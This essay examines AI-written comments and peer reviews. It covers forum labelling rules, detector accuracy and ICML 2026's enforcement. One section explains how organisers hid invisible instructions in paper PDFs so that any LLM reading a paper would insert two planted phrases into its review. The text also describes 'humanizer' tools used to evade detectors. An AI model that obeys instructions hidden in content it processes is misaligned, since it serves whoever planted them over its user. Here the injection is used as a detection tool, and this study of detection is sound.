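In the first of three invented cases, a researcher dictates an objection to a paper, and an LLM removes the false starts and arranges the rest into two paragraphs. She reads them and posts them under her own name. The thinking is hers, she considers it worth the authors' time, and she can answer questions about it. TsviBT's and Raemon's arguments give little reason to object to this. The remaining danger is that the LLM slightly changes her meaning, for example by turning a hunch ("I'd be surprised if this held for larger models") into a flat prediction ("This will not hold for larger models"). Checking how confident each sentence sounds would help readers more than putting a label on the comment.

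Suppose someone posts an LLM's proof that a theorem in an alignment paper fails without an extra assumption. The proof is correct, but neither the poster nor anyone else in the thread understands it. If it is a formal proof, anybody can run a proof checker on it without taking the poster's word. If it is in ordinary prose, finding out whether it is correct could take readers days. A mathematician who wrote "I have been through this and I believe it" would give them a reason to spend that time, but a poster who cannot follow the proof gives them very little reason to.

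Readers might reasonably ignore a correct proof but act on it once it is in a form that a checker can verify. Even after a checker has accepted the proof, somebody has to understand it well enough to say whether the missing assumption damages the rest of the paper. A ban on LLM text would exclude this valuable proof, whereas a label would do it no harm, because anyone can verify it.

In the last case, a user objects that a paper on deception probes "conflates a model's representation of deceiving someone with its representation of being tested". The authors ask which of their experiments would come out differently if it were true, and the user cannot say. The user's confidence is therefore weak evidence for the objection, though the objection may still be right. The authors can check it if that is quick, and otherwise they can reasonably leave it. TsviBT thinks that nobody is obliged to respond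 to text that is not testimony. The authors seem to have no obligation to respond here either, even if the user wrote every word, since people bluffed in comment threads long before LLMs.

Follow-up questions have also become a weaker test, because the commenter can paste them into a chatbot and post the answer. If the answer names an experiment and predicts a result, the authors can test that prediction, and the exchange was useful whoever wrote the answer. If they wanted to know whether someone with relevant experience holds this view, they would learn more from a live conversation.

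### LessWrong's rules

LessWrong's 2025 policy relied mainly on the poster's own judgement. Established users could get help from an LLM if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result and left out whatever they could not verify or did not understand. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. They were also to avoid typical AI-assistant style. Unedited LLM text could go in a labelled section that readers had to click to open, provided the rest made sense without it.

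A comment posted under LessWrong's 2025 policy already made a milder version of the testimony argument, describing AI-generated text as "much less" the poster's testimony and more correlated with what is already in circulation. The policy worked badly. The moderators said its ban on typical AI style amounted to a ban on LLM writing, which they enforced fairly consistently against new users and very inconsistently against established ones.

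Under the March 2026 policy, authors must put what LessWrong calls "LLM output" in a block that carries the name of the model. The definition covers a good deal of text that people have worked on themselves:

| How the text came about | Does it need a label? |
|---|---|
| An LLM wrote all of it | Yes |
| An LLM wrote it and a person revised it | Yes |
| A person wrote it and an LLM revised it substantially | Yes |
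| A person wrote it and an LLM revised it lightly | No |
| A person wrote it, using facts or arguments found with an LLM's help | No |
| Code | No |

The moderators use "substantially" to mean roughly that the LLM rewrote several sentences in a row or added paragraphs. Suggested changes to a few scattered sentences count as light editing. A draft needs no label if its writer reads an LLM's criticism and makes the changes by hand, and one moderator thought anyone writing something serious should do this. The exemption for code would presumably cover a proof written for a proof checker.

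The site already automatically rejected new users' posts that scored above a threshold on an AI detector. Under the new policy, the moderators lowered the threshold and extended the screening to established users, but exempted text inside the labelled blocks. The announcement mentions this screening only for posts, although much of the criticism on a forum comes in comments.

Several readers complained that they could hardly see the blocks, which differ from the surrounding text mainly in their font. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, replied that the aim was to let curious readers find out where a passage came from. He feared that a more noticeable design would discourage authors from using the blocks. But a reader who misses the label will take the passage for the author's own words, which is what the policy is meant to prevent.

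LessWrong's rules for AI agents (LLM systems that can act on their own) have not changed since 2025. An agent may write and submit text, but the main author must be an existing human account whose owner puts substantial thought into the text and vouches for it. The one exception is that an agent may post without a human collaborator if it has little-known information that it has good reason to think would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

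The March policy was still in force in December 2026, when Ruby (2026), a member of the LessWrong team, described in *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty* how the site enforces it with the detector Pangram. Ruby sampled 80 submissions by new users and 80 by established users from each year. Pangram flagged 16% of the new users' submissions in 2024 and 74% in 2026. For established users, the share rose from 3% to 6%. If Pangram is even roughly right, moderators who relied on new users to judge their own text would be trusting a group in which most people now submit LLM writing.

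### Why disclosure failed at the EA Forum

The EA Forum (2026) at first required authors to disclose LLM writing at the top of a post, under a policy in force by May 2026. The moderators did not want a ban, because some writers find LLMs very helpful and some readers don't mind the results. They also did not want to rely on votes alone, because they had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas.

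Disclosure failed in two ways. Some people disclosed too much, adding notices when they had used AI only for research or had not used it at all. One reader thought the warning box was scaring authors into mentioning even copy-editing. Other people disclosed too little, opening low-effort AI posts by saying they had substantially edited the text and endorsed it, when they might have done almost no editing. Such posts are further evidence for the LessWrong moderators' view that an author's endorsement is a poor guide, though some of these authors may have been dishonest and not merely mistaken.

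On July 3, 2026, the EA Forum replaced mandatory disclosure with automatic labels. Pangram scans every post, and the site labels it as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI writing would go unlabelled, and authors can dispute the result. Authors can no longer avoid a label by claiming to have edited the text, but the label describes only the wording, so a post that its author has checked line by line could get the same label as one that nobody has read.

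The EA Forum does not label comments or "quick takes" (short informal posts). It only asks people to disclose when they use AI to write them. A user who feeds popular posts into an LLM and publishes the replies to build a reputation can expect a ban for spam. Otherwise, readers depend on people choosing to disclose, and disclosure was unreliable for posts even when the site required it.

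## Detecting machine-written reviews from their text

A venue that cannot rely on disclosure can try to detect machine-written reviews from their text. Estimating what share of all reviews are machine-written is much easier than judging whether a particular review is, because false positives and false negatives partly cancel out in the total, and researchers can measure any remaining bias on reviews from before LLMs. These errors do not cancel out for an individual reviewer, whom a false positive can expose to a false accusation.

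### Estimating a share from word frequencies

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, certain adjectives became far more common in conference reviews. At ICLR 2024, a sentence in a review was 9.8 times as likely as before to contain "commendable" and 34.7 times as likely to contain "meticulous". In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) used such shifts to estimate how much of the text came from LLMs.

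Their method treats a large body of reviews as a mixture in which LLMs produced a fraction *a* of the sentences and people produced the rest, 1 − *a*. Suppose a word appears in 1 of every 1,000 sentences by people and 30 of every 1,000 by an LLM (these numbers are invented). If it appears in 4 of every 1,000 sentences in a new batch of reviews, then

(1 − *a*) × 1 + *a* × 30 = 4,

so *a* is 3/29, or about 10%.

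One word would give a shaky estimate, so Liang and colleagues used every adjective except technical terms. They took the human frequencies from ICLR reviews written before ChatGPT, and the LLM frequencies from reviews they generated by giving an LLM the papers and the conference's own reviewing instructions. From these they calculated two probabilities for each new sentence *x*: *P*(*x*), that a person's sentence would contain exactly those adjectives, and *Q*(*x*), that an LLM's would. They then chose the *a* that maximises

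Σ log[(1 − *a*) *P*(*x*) + *a* *Q*(*x*)],

where the sum runs over all the sentences. This is the fraction that makes the observed adjectives most probable. At no point does the method decide who wrote any particular sentence.

To test the method, the researchers mixed human and LLM reviews in known proportions, from 0 to 25% LLM. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true share for ICLR and NeurIPS, and within 2.4 for a robotics conference. For real reviews, the method estimated an LLM share of 6.5% at the robotics conference in 2023, 9.1% at NeurIPS 2023, 10.6% at ICLR 2024 and 16.9% at EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. The estimate for ICLR 2023, whose reviews predate ChatGPT, was 1.6%. The estimated share in reviews for *Nature* and its sister journals did not rise significantly.

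These estimates are shares of sentences, so 10% could mean that LLMs wrote one review in ten from start to finish or a tenth of every review. Having ChatGPT correct typos and grammar barely raised the estimate, but when an LLM expanded a person's outline into a full review, the method counted nearly all of the result as LLM text. Liang and colleagues therefore do not conclude that many reviewers had left the whole review to an LLM. The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, reviews whose writers reported low confidence, and reviews by people who replied less to authors. These patterns are consistent with reviewers being in a hurry, but they don't prove that haste was the reason.

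The estimates are now mainly of historical interest. They relied on adjectives typical of ChatGPT in 2023, and repeating the exercise would require new samples from the models that reviewers currently use.

### A fifth of the reviews at ICLR 2026

In November 2025, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University grew suspicious of wordy reviews that asked for unusual statistical analyses, and offered a reward to anyone who would scan the ICLR 2026 submissions for AI text. According to *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, Slashdot's summary of a *Nature* report, the detection company Pangram Labs took up the offer and screened all 75,800 reviews. Pangram classified 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*). More than half showed some AI involvement.

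Pangram got its figure by classifying each review separately and counting the results. As a control, the company ran the same model, EditLens, on ICLR reviews from 2022. It classified none of them as fully AI-generated and about 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited by AI. Pangram has a commercial interest in the result, but the control makes it hard to argue that thousands of the 15,899 reviews came from people who had used no AI. The control can't test how EditLens classifies reviews that a person drafted and an LLM then reworked, because hardly anyone was doing that when the 2022 reviews were written.

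Reviews in which Pangram found more AI involvement were longer and gave higher scores. Emi argues that reviewers must therefore be delegating their judgement to the LLM, since using it only to reword their opinions would not change the scores. This inference is reasonable but not secure, because reviewers who use an LLM may already be more lenient or less sure of themselves.

ICLR had allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. In its first response, a day after Pangram's post, ICLR said it would use detectors only to pick out reviews for area chairs to examine. It reserved penalties for very poor reviews with false claims, misrepresentations or invented references. The penalties could include desk rejection of the reviewer's own papers, without a decision based on full review.

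According to ICLR's retrospective on the conference, the organisers eventually ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely LLM-generated. Area chairs were to treat this as one sign of quality among others, much like extreme brevity. Reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flag for poor work will lose their place in the reviewer pool. The organisers considered the detectors far from perfect and did not want to punish reviewers who had used an LLM for the writing but made reasonable judgements.

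### How a detector judges a single review

Developers build a trained detector by collecting many texts by people, having LLMs write counterparts on the same subjects, and training a classifier to tell them apart. Pangram and GPTZero work this way. Other detectors need no such training. They use a language model to measure how predictable a text's words are, since LLMs tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Binoculars, a free detector of this type, compares the predictions of two models.

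A detector gives each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it flags the text. A higher threshold lowers the false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, but lets more machine-written text through. A detector that catches 95% of machine-written reviews may still be useless if it also flags many human-written ones.

Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, tested 18 openly available detectors on reviews for ICLR and NeurIPS. Their collection has 788,984 reviews, half written by people and half by five LLMs from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. In their main tests, they used only human reviews from before ChatGPT, to be sure that people had written them. Binoculars, the best of the 18 detectors, caught only 17% of the GPT-4o reviews at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

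General detectors don't use the paper under review, which a conference always has. Yu and colleagues built Anchor (unrelated to anchored criticism) to make use of it. Anchor has an LLM review the same paper, then converts that review and the suspect one into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. If the two embeddings are similar enough, Anchor flags the suspect review. Because the reviewer could have used any LLM, Anchor can generate reviews with several and flag a close match to any of them. At the same 0.1% setting, it caught 63.5% of the GPT-4o reviews.

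*Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison point by point. It builds on the observation that different models tend to raise similar points about a paper, while people raise more unusual ones. An LLM splits the suspect review into single claims, and the method discards those that only summarise the paper. It then finds the closest match to each remaining claim in three AI-written reviews of the same paper. Those reviews give the paper the same score as the suspect review, so that a difference of opinion isn't mistaken for a difference of authorship. A classifier uses the closeness of the matches and measures of wording, such as predictability, to label the review as human-written, written by a person and refined by an LLM, or fully AI-generated.

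The data came from 800 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022. The dataset contained 3,065 human reviews, 12,332 LLM-refined versions of those reviews, and 6,768 reviews written from scratch by LLMs. The table shows how many fully AI-generated reviews each detector caught when distinguishing them from purely human ones.

| Detector | Test | Caught at 0.1% false positives | Caught at 1% false positives |
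|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | Yu and colleagues, GPT-4o reviews | 17% | 45% |
| Anchor | Yu and colleagues, GPT-4o reviews | 64% | 89% |
| Binoculars | Duarte and colleagues | 1% | 6% |
| Anchor | Duarte and colleagues | 54% | 71% |
| EditLens | Duarte and colleagues | 61% | 96% |
| Sem-Detect | Duarte and colleagues | 76% | 97% |

Binoculars, a free detector that looked usable on GPT-4o, was close to worthless a year later in the test that used models from 2025, though the two tests differ in other ways too. Sem-Detect's performance also depends on which models it was trained on. It recognised 91% of AI-generated reviews when they came from the models in its training data, 67% when they came from other models, and 65% when the prompts were new as well. Most of its mistakes were cautious, because it tended to class doubtful reviews as refined by an LLM rather than fully generated. It put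 35% of purely human reviews in the refined class but only 0.7% in the AI-generated class.

Sem-Detect exploits the tendency of AI reviews to raise similar points, which also makes a second AI review less informative than a second human one. If models raised more varied points, their reviews would be more useful to an editor and harder to detect.

### What a flag is worth

Even a good detector can produce flags that are often wrong if it searches for something rare. Suppose a conference has 75,800 reviews, as ICLR 2026 did, and uses a detector that catches 95% of machine-written reviews and wrongly flags 0.5% of human-written ones. If *b* is the share of reviews that are machine-written, the chance that a flag is right is

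0.95 × *b* / (0.95 × *b* + 0.005 × (1 − *b*)).

| Share that is machine-written | Machine-written reviews flagged | Human-written reviews flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 15,122 | 299 | 98% |
| 1% | 720 | 375 | 66% |

The same detector wrongly flags a few hundred people in each row. Those people are a small share of everyone flagged when machine-written reviews are common, because the detector also makes 15,000 correct flags, but they are a third of everyone flagged when such reviews are rare.

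The same reasoning applies to forums. In Ruby's 2026 sample from LessWrong, Pangram flagged 74% of new users' submissions and 6% of established users'. If Pangram's error rates matched those in the example, about 1 in 700 flags on new users' submissions would be wrong, compared with about 1 in 13 on established users'. A moderator should therefore want more evidence before acting against an established user than against a new one.

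ICLR's rule that two detectors must agree can greatly reduce false flags if the detectors' errors are independent. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared an open version of Pangram with Binoculars on 1.77 million web pages from before 2022. Both detectors wrongly flagged 5,278 of the pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. Two detectors with independent errors that each wrongly flag 0.5% of human reviews would both flag the same review only about once in 40,000. The rule will miss machine-written reviews that only one detector catches. It may also protect people less well if an LLM has polished their reviews, because both detectors could be reacting to the same real traces of an LLM.

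### Reviews that a person wrote and an LLM polished

Many venues let reviewers use an LLM to improve their prose but not to supply the content. To enforce such a rule, a detector must distinguish a review polished by an LLM from one generated by it, which is much harder than distinguishing a generated review from one written without an LLM.

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews with different amounts of AI involvement. They started from 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier. For the polished versions, they gave an LLM the review without the paper and told it to improve the grammar, flow and clarity while preserving the meaning. They discarded any result more than 25% longer than the original. The table shows the share that Pangram and GPTZero labelled "AI" in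 the part of the test with newer models and more varied prompts. It counts "mixed" labels as "human", which gives reviewers the benefit of the doubt.

| How the review came about | Pangram: "AI" | GPTZero: "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 0% | 1.0% |
| A person wrote it and an LLM polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| An LLM expanded a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| An LLM wrote it from the paper and the reviewing guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |

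The 0% rate for human reviews may be slightly too low, since these old reviews are public and Pangram could have trained on them. The 3.1% rate for polished reviews matters more. If 21% of the 75,800 reviews in the example were machine-written and half of the human-written ones had been polished this way, Pangram would wrongly flag about 930 reviews, but about 94% of its flags would still be right. If only 1% were machine-written, most flags would be wrong. Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences cannot currently use detectors to enforce rules that allow AI only for polishing.

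Duarte and colleagues report almost the same error rate and count it as a success. Sem-Detect classified fewer than 3.5% of refined reviews as AI-generated. Both views are fair, because an error rate of 3% is low enough for choosing which reviews an area chair should reread but far too high for punishing people automatically.

A blanket ban on LLMs would not solve the problem either, because most breaches would go unnoticed. Pangram labelled about 75% of the polished reviews "human". Reviewers can also run their text through a "humanizer", a tool that paraphrases AI text to evade detection. Humanizing cut the share of generated reviews that Pangram labelled "AI" from 100% to 45%, although Pangram labelled most of the rest "mixed". GPTZero still labelled 87% of the humanized generated reviews "AI", but it also gave that label to 66% of the polished human reviews after they were humanized.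 A reviewer who used a humanizer to avoid a false accusation would have made one much more likely.

Saha and colleagues also argue that Pangram's 21% for ICLR 2026 is probably too high. Even if LLMs had carefully polished every human-written review at the conference, a 3.1% error rate would account for only about 2.5 of the 21 percentage points. Careless polishing could explain more. When the prompt included the paper or didn't ask for the content to be preserved, LLMs often added their own criticisms, and Pangram labelled around a fifth of such reviews "AI". If reviewers jotted down their main points and had an LLM write them up, Pangram would label almost all of those reviews fully AI-generated.

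Sem-Detect gives a much lower figure for fully AI-generated reviews. On reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers, it classed 5% as fully generated and 61% as refined by an LLM, while EditLens classed 24% as fully generated and 32% as refined. Sem-Detect misses about a third of generated reviews from unfamiliar models, but correcting for that would raise its estimate only to 7% or 8%. It would have to miss about four in five to be consistent with EditLens. More likely, the two methods differ in how they classify reviews that combine human and LLM work. EditLens measures how much of the wording came from an LLM, while Sem-Detect also considers whether the points were the reviewer's own.

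So 21% is a believable estimate of the share of reviews that are machine-written in the ordinary sense, meaning that their words came mainly from an LLM. It is probably too high for the share in which no person formed an opinion of the paper.

### Pangram in other hands

The EA Forum's moderators found Pangram "remarkably accurate" when they used it privately to decide whether posts needed a disclosure. Their judgment is useful evidence because they read a great many posts, but they seldom find out for certain who wrote one. Mostly they can only compare Pangram's result with their own impression, and both might be wrong about an author whose natural style resembles an LLM's.

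Tests on texts of known origin also support a very low false positive rate for purely human writing. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (October 2026) reported that Pangram wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human-written abstracts, a rate of 0.02%, with a 95% confidence interval extending to 0.11%. At 0.02%, the detector would wrongly flag only 12 to 15 reviews in the example of 75,800, and 98% of its flags would be right even if just 1% of reviews were machine-written. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false positives in 200 human texts, although a sample that small cannot rule out a rate of about 1.5%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also found very few false positives among essays from before ChatGPT when it counted only the "AI" label. The rate was much higher when it also counted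 "mixed", so a venue that wants to avoid false accusations should disregard that label.

Pangram is less dependable at catching AI text. In the test on abstracts, the share of AI rewrites it missed varied greatly with the model used, reaching four in five for Muse-Glimmer. A reviewer who happened to use such a model could escape detection without trying to.

Light editing remains the main problem for detection. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged none of a set of abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but 64% of them after a light AI edit. Saha and colleagues found a far lower rate, 3.1%, for polished reviews. Part of the gap may arise because they counted only the "AI" label as a flag. But even with "mixed" included, Pangram flagged only about a quarter of their polished reviews, so the editing prompts and the type of text probably mattered too. Any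 error rate for "AI-edited text" therefore needs to specify how an LLM edited it.

Short texts may be another weakness. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (July 2026), deBoer describes being accused of using AI for part of an old essay. Pangram rated the passage, about 300 words long, as 100% AI-written, but rated the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that passage, as 100% human. He says he used no AI. This is one writer's case, but the reviews in Saha and colleagues' test averaged only about 350 words, and forum comments are often shorter. One mistake matters little in a full paper because Pangram has many passages to judge, but a review may contain only one.

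None of these tests used criticism of alignment research. Sem-Detect worked as well on reviews from a medical imaging conference as on those it was trained for, which is encouraging, but that conference also deals mainly with machine learning. An alignment journal would make fewer false accusations because it handles far fewer reviews, and its editor can ask the reviewer about a flagged review. Conferences with thousands of reviewers have looked for firmer proof, for example by hiding phrases in papers for an LLM to repeat in its review.

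### Origin and correctness

Detection can show whether an LLM wrote a review, but not whether the review's criticism is right. Even a perfect detector would flag a sound objection from an LLM and pass a mistaken one from a person.

Detectors that examine wording may not show where a review's ideas came from. If a reviewer restates an AI's points in their own words, the review will probably pass as human-written. Sem-Detect might detect that the points are typical of an LLM, but a careful person who finds a paper's most obvious flaw will also make a point typical of an LLM. Duarte and colleagues accept that the difference between human and LLM points may fade as models produce more original criticism, and ask whether the origin of a sound idea would then matter.

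For now, flagging a sentence as machine-written is most useful when an editor cannot easily check the claim, such as "the contribution is limited". The editor might accept that judgment from a specialist who had read the paper. If an LLM wrote it, the editor has no specialist's opinion to rely on and needs to find out whether the reviewer has formed one.

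## What happened when a large conference restricted AI use by reviewers

The organisers of ICML 2026 wanted stronger evidence than a text detector's score before punishing reviewers for using LLMs, so they hid instructions to LLMs in the papers they sent out for review. They rejected 497 submissions because a reviewer tied to each had broken a promise not to use AI. They also ran a randomised experiment on their rules and then surveyed reviewers about what they had actually done.

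### Two policies at one conference

ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. That November, the organisers surveyed past reviewers about what to do next. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% of respondents strongly preferred a total ban, while about 30% strongly preferred being allowed to use LLMs. About 40% said that losing LLM help with writing would hamper them and that they might stop reviewing. Only 74 of the 500 people surveyed replied, so these figures are rough. The organisers decided to offer two policies.

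The conservative policy prohibited LLMs at every stage, except for inadvertent use through tools such as web search and spelling checkers. ICML's permissive policy allowed reviewers to ask an LLM to explain concepts, find related work and polish the finished review. They could upload the paper to a service that did not train on it and limited how long it kept the data. They could not ask for a summary, a list of strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors, or an outline or draft of the review.

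The organisers knew that allowing LLM polishing would make text detectors less useful for enforcement, and admitted they could not realistically check which services people used.

Authors could require the conservative policy, which banned AI use, for their paper or accept either policy. Of 23,918 papers in the main track, 29% required the ban, and any reviewer who was an author of such a paper had to be willing to follow it. Of the 16,824 reviewers the organisers asked, 16% preferred the conservative policy, 34% preferred the permissive one and 50% would accept either. Each reviewer then received one policy for all the papers they reviewed, and about 63% ended up under the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that none of them had strongly preferred the permissive policy.

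### How the planted phrases worked

The organisers adapted a method from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. One of its inventors, Nihar Shah, was also the conference's scientific integrity chair. The check had five steps:

1. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they drew two of these phrases at random.
3. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF, readable by an LLM but not visible to a person, to include both phrases in the review.
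4. They searched the submitted reviews for the two phrases belonging to each paper.
5. A person inspected every match, for example to make sure that the reviewer had not simply noticed the instruction and mentioned it.

The dictionary's 170,000 phrases form about 14 billion possible pairs. A reviewer who has neither seen the instruction nor given the paper to an LLM can include the right pair only by luck. A detector that learns from past reviews may repeatedly flag the same person because their natural style resembles an LLM's. A person's style is very unlikely to produce a match with planted phrases, because the organisers choose them at random.

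Rao and colleagues control the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of wrongly flagging at least one human-written review among all those tested. This is stricter than keeping the false positive rate low, because even a detector with a false positive rate of 0.02% would almost certainly flag at least one of 53,000 human-written reviews. ICML's organisers calculated a family-wise error rate of 0.0001, or about one chance in 10,000 of wrongly flagging any of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy.

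The reasoning behind such a figure is fairly simple. Suppose that there are *N* possible pairs and that a human-written review happens to contain *m* of them. Because the organisers drew the paper's pair at random, the chance that it is one of those *m* is *m* / *N*. The chance of at least one false match among all the reviews cannot be greater than the sum of the individual chances:

family-wise error rate ≤ (*m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub> + … + *m*<sub>*n*</sub>) / *N*.

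If each of the 53,000 reviews happened to contain eight phrases from the dictionary, each would contain 28 pairs, and the bound would be 53,000 × 28 / 14.4 billion, or about 0.0001. So the organisers' figure is believable even if ordinary reviews contain several of the phrases.

A smaller set of phrases needs more careful statistics. Rao and colleagues tested a version in which the LLM had to begin the review with one of 1,200 openings. The usual remedy for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error equally among the reviews. But a review that starts with one of the openings has a 1 in 1,200 chance of a false match, so a conference with more than 60 reviews that wanted a family-wise error rate of 5% could not flag any of them. Rao and colleagues instead count how often the candidate phrases occur across all the reviews. If the total is too high, they set aside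 the reviews or phrases that contribute most, before looking at which phrase belongs to which paper. This method produced no false positives on more than 10,000 ICLR reviews of papers without planted phrases.

The error rate covers only matches that occur by chance. A match shows that an LLM processed the paper and some of its output reached the review, but not that the LLM formed the reviewer's opinion. The organisers said they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or anyone's intentions. A match was enough to show a violation by reviewers who had agreed not to use an LLM. It would not be enough under the permissive policy, because a reviewer might have uploaded the paper to ask about a concept and then had the same LLM polish the review.

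An alignment journal could use this check with only a few dozen reviews, since it would not need samples of how its reviewers write. The check would be of little use on LessWrong or for preprints, because commenters there read a public copy and many have made no promise about how they use LLMs while reading.

### Who was caught

The check flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers under the conservative policy, about 1.5% of the reviews written under that policy and 1% of all reviews. The organisers deleted the flagged reviews. They also deleted the remaining reviews by the 51 reviewers who had more than half of their reviews flagged, and removed these people from the reviewer pool.

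ICML has a reciprocal reviewing system, in which each submission's authors nominate one of themselves to review other papers. Of the 506 flagged reviewers, 398 had been nominated this way. The organisers desk-rejected the 497 submissions for which they had been nominated, about 2% of all submissions, without regard to merit. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission.

Agarwal and colleagues expected the check to catch only "some of the most egregious and careless uses", in which a reviewer gives the PDF to an LLM and copies its answer. In their tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The check was also publicly known for almost the entire review period.

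Flagged reviewers had an average of 1.6 flagged reviews each, and about 90% had no more than half of their reviews flagged. Since models usually obeyed the instruction, most of these reviewers probably did not copy every review from an LLM. They may have used one for a paper they found difficult or started too late, although the check cannot show why.

Removing the reviews also caused trouble for people who had followed the rules. Some area chairs had to find new reviewers, and the organisers warned that people whose papers had been rejected might stop responding. Some rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, so other reviewers' work on them was wasted.

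### The randomised experiment

Kim and colleagues, including the four program chairs, tested whether the policy affected the reviews. For one comparison, they took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and moved a random 10% to the conservative one. The table shows the results.

| Outcome | Moved to the conservative policy | Left under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
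| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Mean review length | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |

The differences in decisions, average scores and average confidence were tiny and not statistically significant. Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy. This comparison probably understates the policies' effect somewhat, because papers under the permissive policy could still have some reviewers following the ban.

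The other comparison avoided that problem by randomising reviewers. Kim and colleagues took reviewers who were willing to follow either policy and assigned 1,008 to the conservative one and 912 to the permissive one. They compared reviews of the same paper, using 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group. Scores differed by an average of 0.002 points, and the permissive group's reviews were 199 characters longer.

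In the comparison of papers, area chairs rated reviews under the permissive policy only 0.08 points higher on a standardised scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length halved that difference, and the researchers found no difference when they compared reviewers of the same paper. Length may well have influenced the area chairs, since people in an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 rated reviews more highly after researchers padded them.

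### How many reviewers used an LLM anyway

Kim and colleagues anonymously surveyed 1,486 reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs in July 2026. Among 732 reviewers under the conservative policy, 22.5% admitted using an LLM despite the ban. Among 425 under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use. These uses included brainstorming feedback or questions (24% of the permissive group), drafting an outline or part of the review (16%), and identifying the paper's strengths or weaknesses (15%).

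Some reviewers had been unsure where the limits were. In the permissive group, 41% had asked an LLM to check technical correctness and 23% had asked it to expand their notes into full text. Kim and colleagues classed both as uses that the policy did not explicitly address. One respondent admitted that they may sometimes have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

Kim and colleagues also ran the detector Pangram on 500 reviews from each group of randomised reviewers. Its results suggested far more LLM use under the ban than the survey or the planted phrases did.

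| Measure | What it counts | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted phrases | Reviews containing both phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Survey | Reviewers who reported any LLM use | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Pangram | Reviews labelled AI-generated or mixed | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The planted phrases give the lowest figure because a review contains both only if the reviewer gives the PDF to an LLM, the model follows the instruction, and both phrases remain in the submitted text. Models that ignored the instruction account for little of the gap. If models had followed it only 80% of the time, correcting for the failures would raise the figure from 1.5% to 1.9%. Most people who admitted using an LLM had probably used it in ways the check could not detect, such as asking about a concept or polishing a paragraph without uploading the paper.

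The survey counts people, while the other two measures count reviews. Someone who used an LLM for one review out of five counts fully in the survey, so we would expect a higher figure than Pangram's. The survey figure is higher under the permissive policy, partly because an LLM that helps a reviewer understand a paper may leave no trace in the review. Under the ban, it is less than half of Pangram's.

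People who broke the ban were probably reluctant to admit it or to take the survey. Only about 7% of reviewers responded, and the researchers excluded everyone caught by the planted phrases. Reviewers with the conference's top reviewing award made up 41% of respondents but only 25% of all reviewers, although reweighting for this barely changed the result. Pangram's figure may also overestimate violations, because it includes the less reliable "mixed" label and perhaps traces of grammar checkers, which the ban allowed as long as any LLM use was inadvertent.

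So 1.5% is best treated as a minimum, and the survey suggests that at least 20% of reviewers broke the ban. Pangram's 51.8% is not a direct measure of violations, but it makes it unlikely that most violators had confessed.

Reviewers drew opposite conclusions from the difficulty of enforcement. Some wanted a complete ban because they thought any permitted use would gradually expand. Others thought unenforceable rules "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors", and preferred that conferences judge the reviews themselves.

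### What the null result leaves open

The experiment compared two policies, not reviews written with and without LLM help. Suppose that using an LLM changes a reviewer's score by *d* points on average, and that the permissive policy increases the share of reviews written with LLM help by *s*. If the policy affects scores only through LLM use, it changes the average score by *s* × *d*. When *s* is small, the average score may therefore change little even if *d* is sizeable.

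Based on Pangram's figures for the randomised reviewers, *s* is 12.8 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference in scores ran from −0.067 to 0.071. Dividing by 0.128 gives a range for *d* of about −0.5 to 0.55 points on the six-point scale, which could matter for a borderline paper. The survey implies a much larger *s* of 69 percentage points, which would narrow the range to about 0.1 points either way. But 69 points is likely too high for the randomised group, because many survey respondents had followed the policy they preferred and some under the ban probably hid their LLM use.

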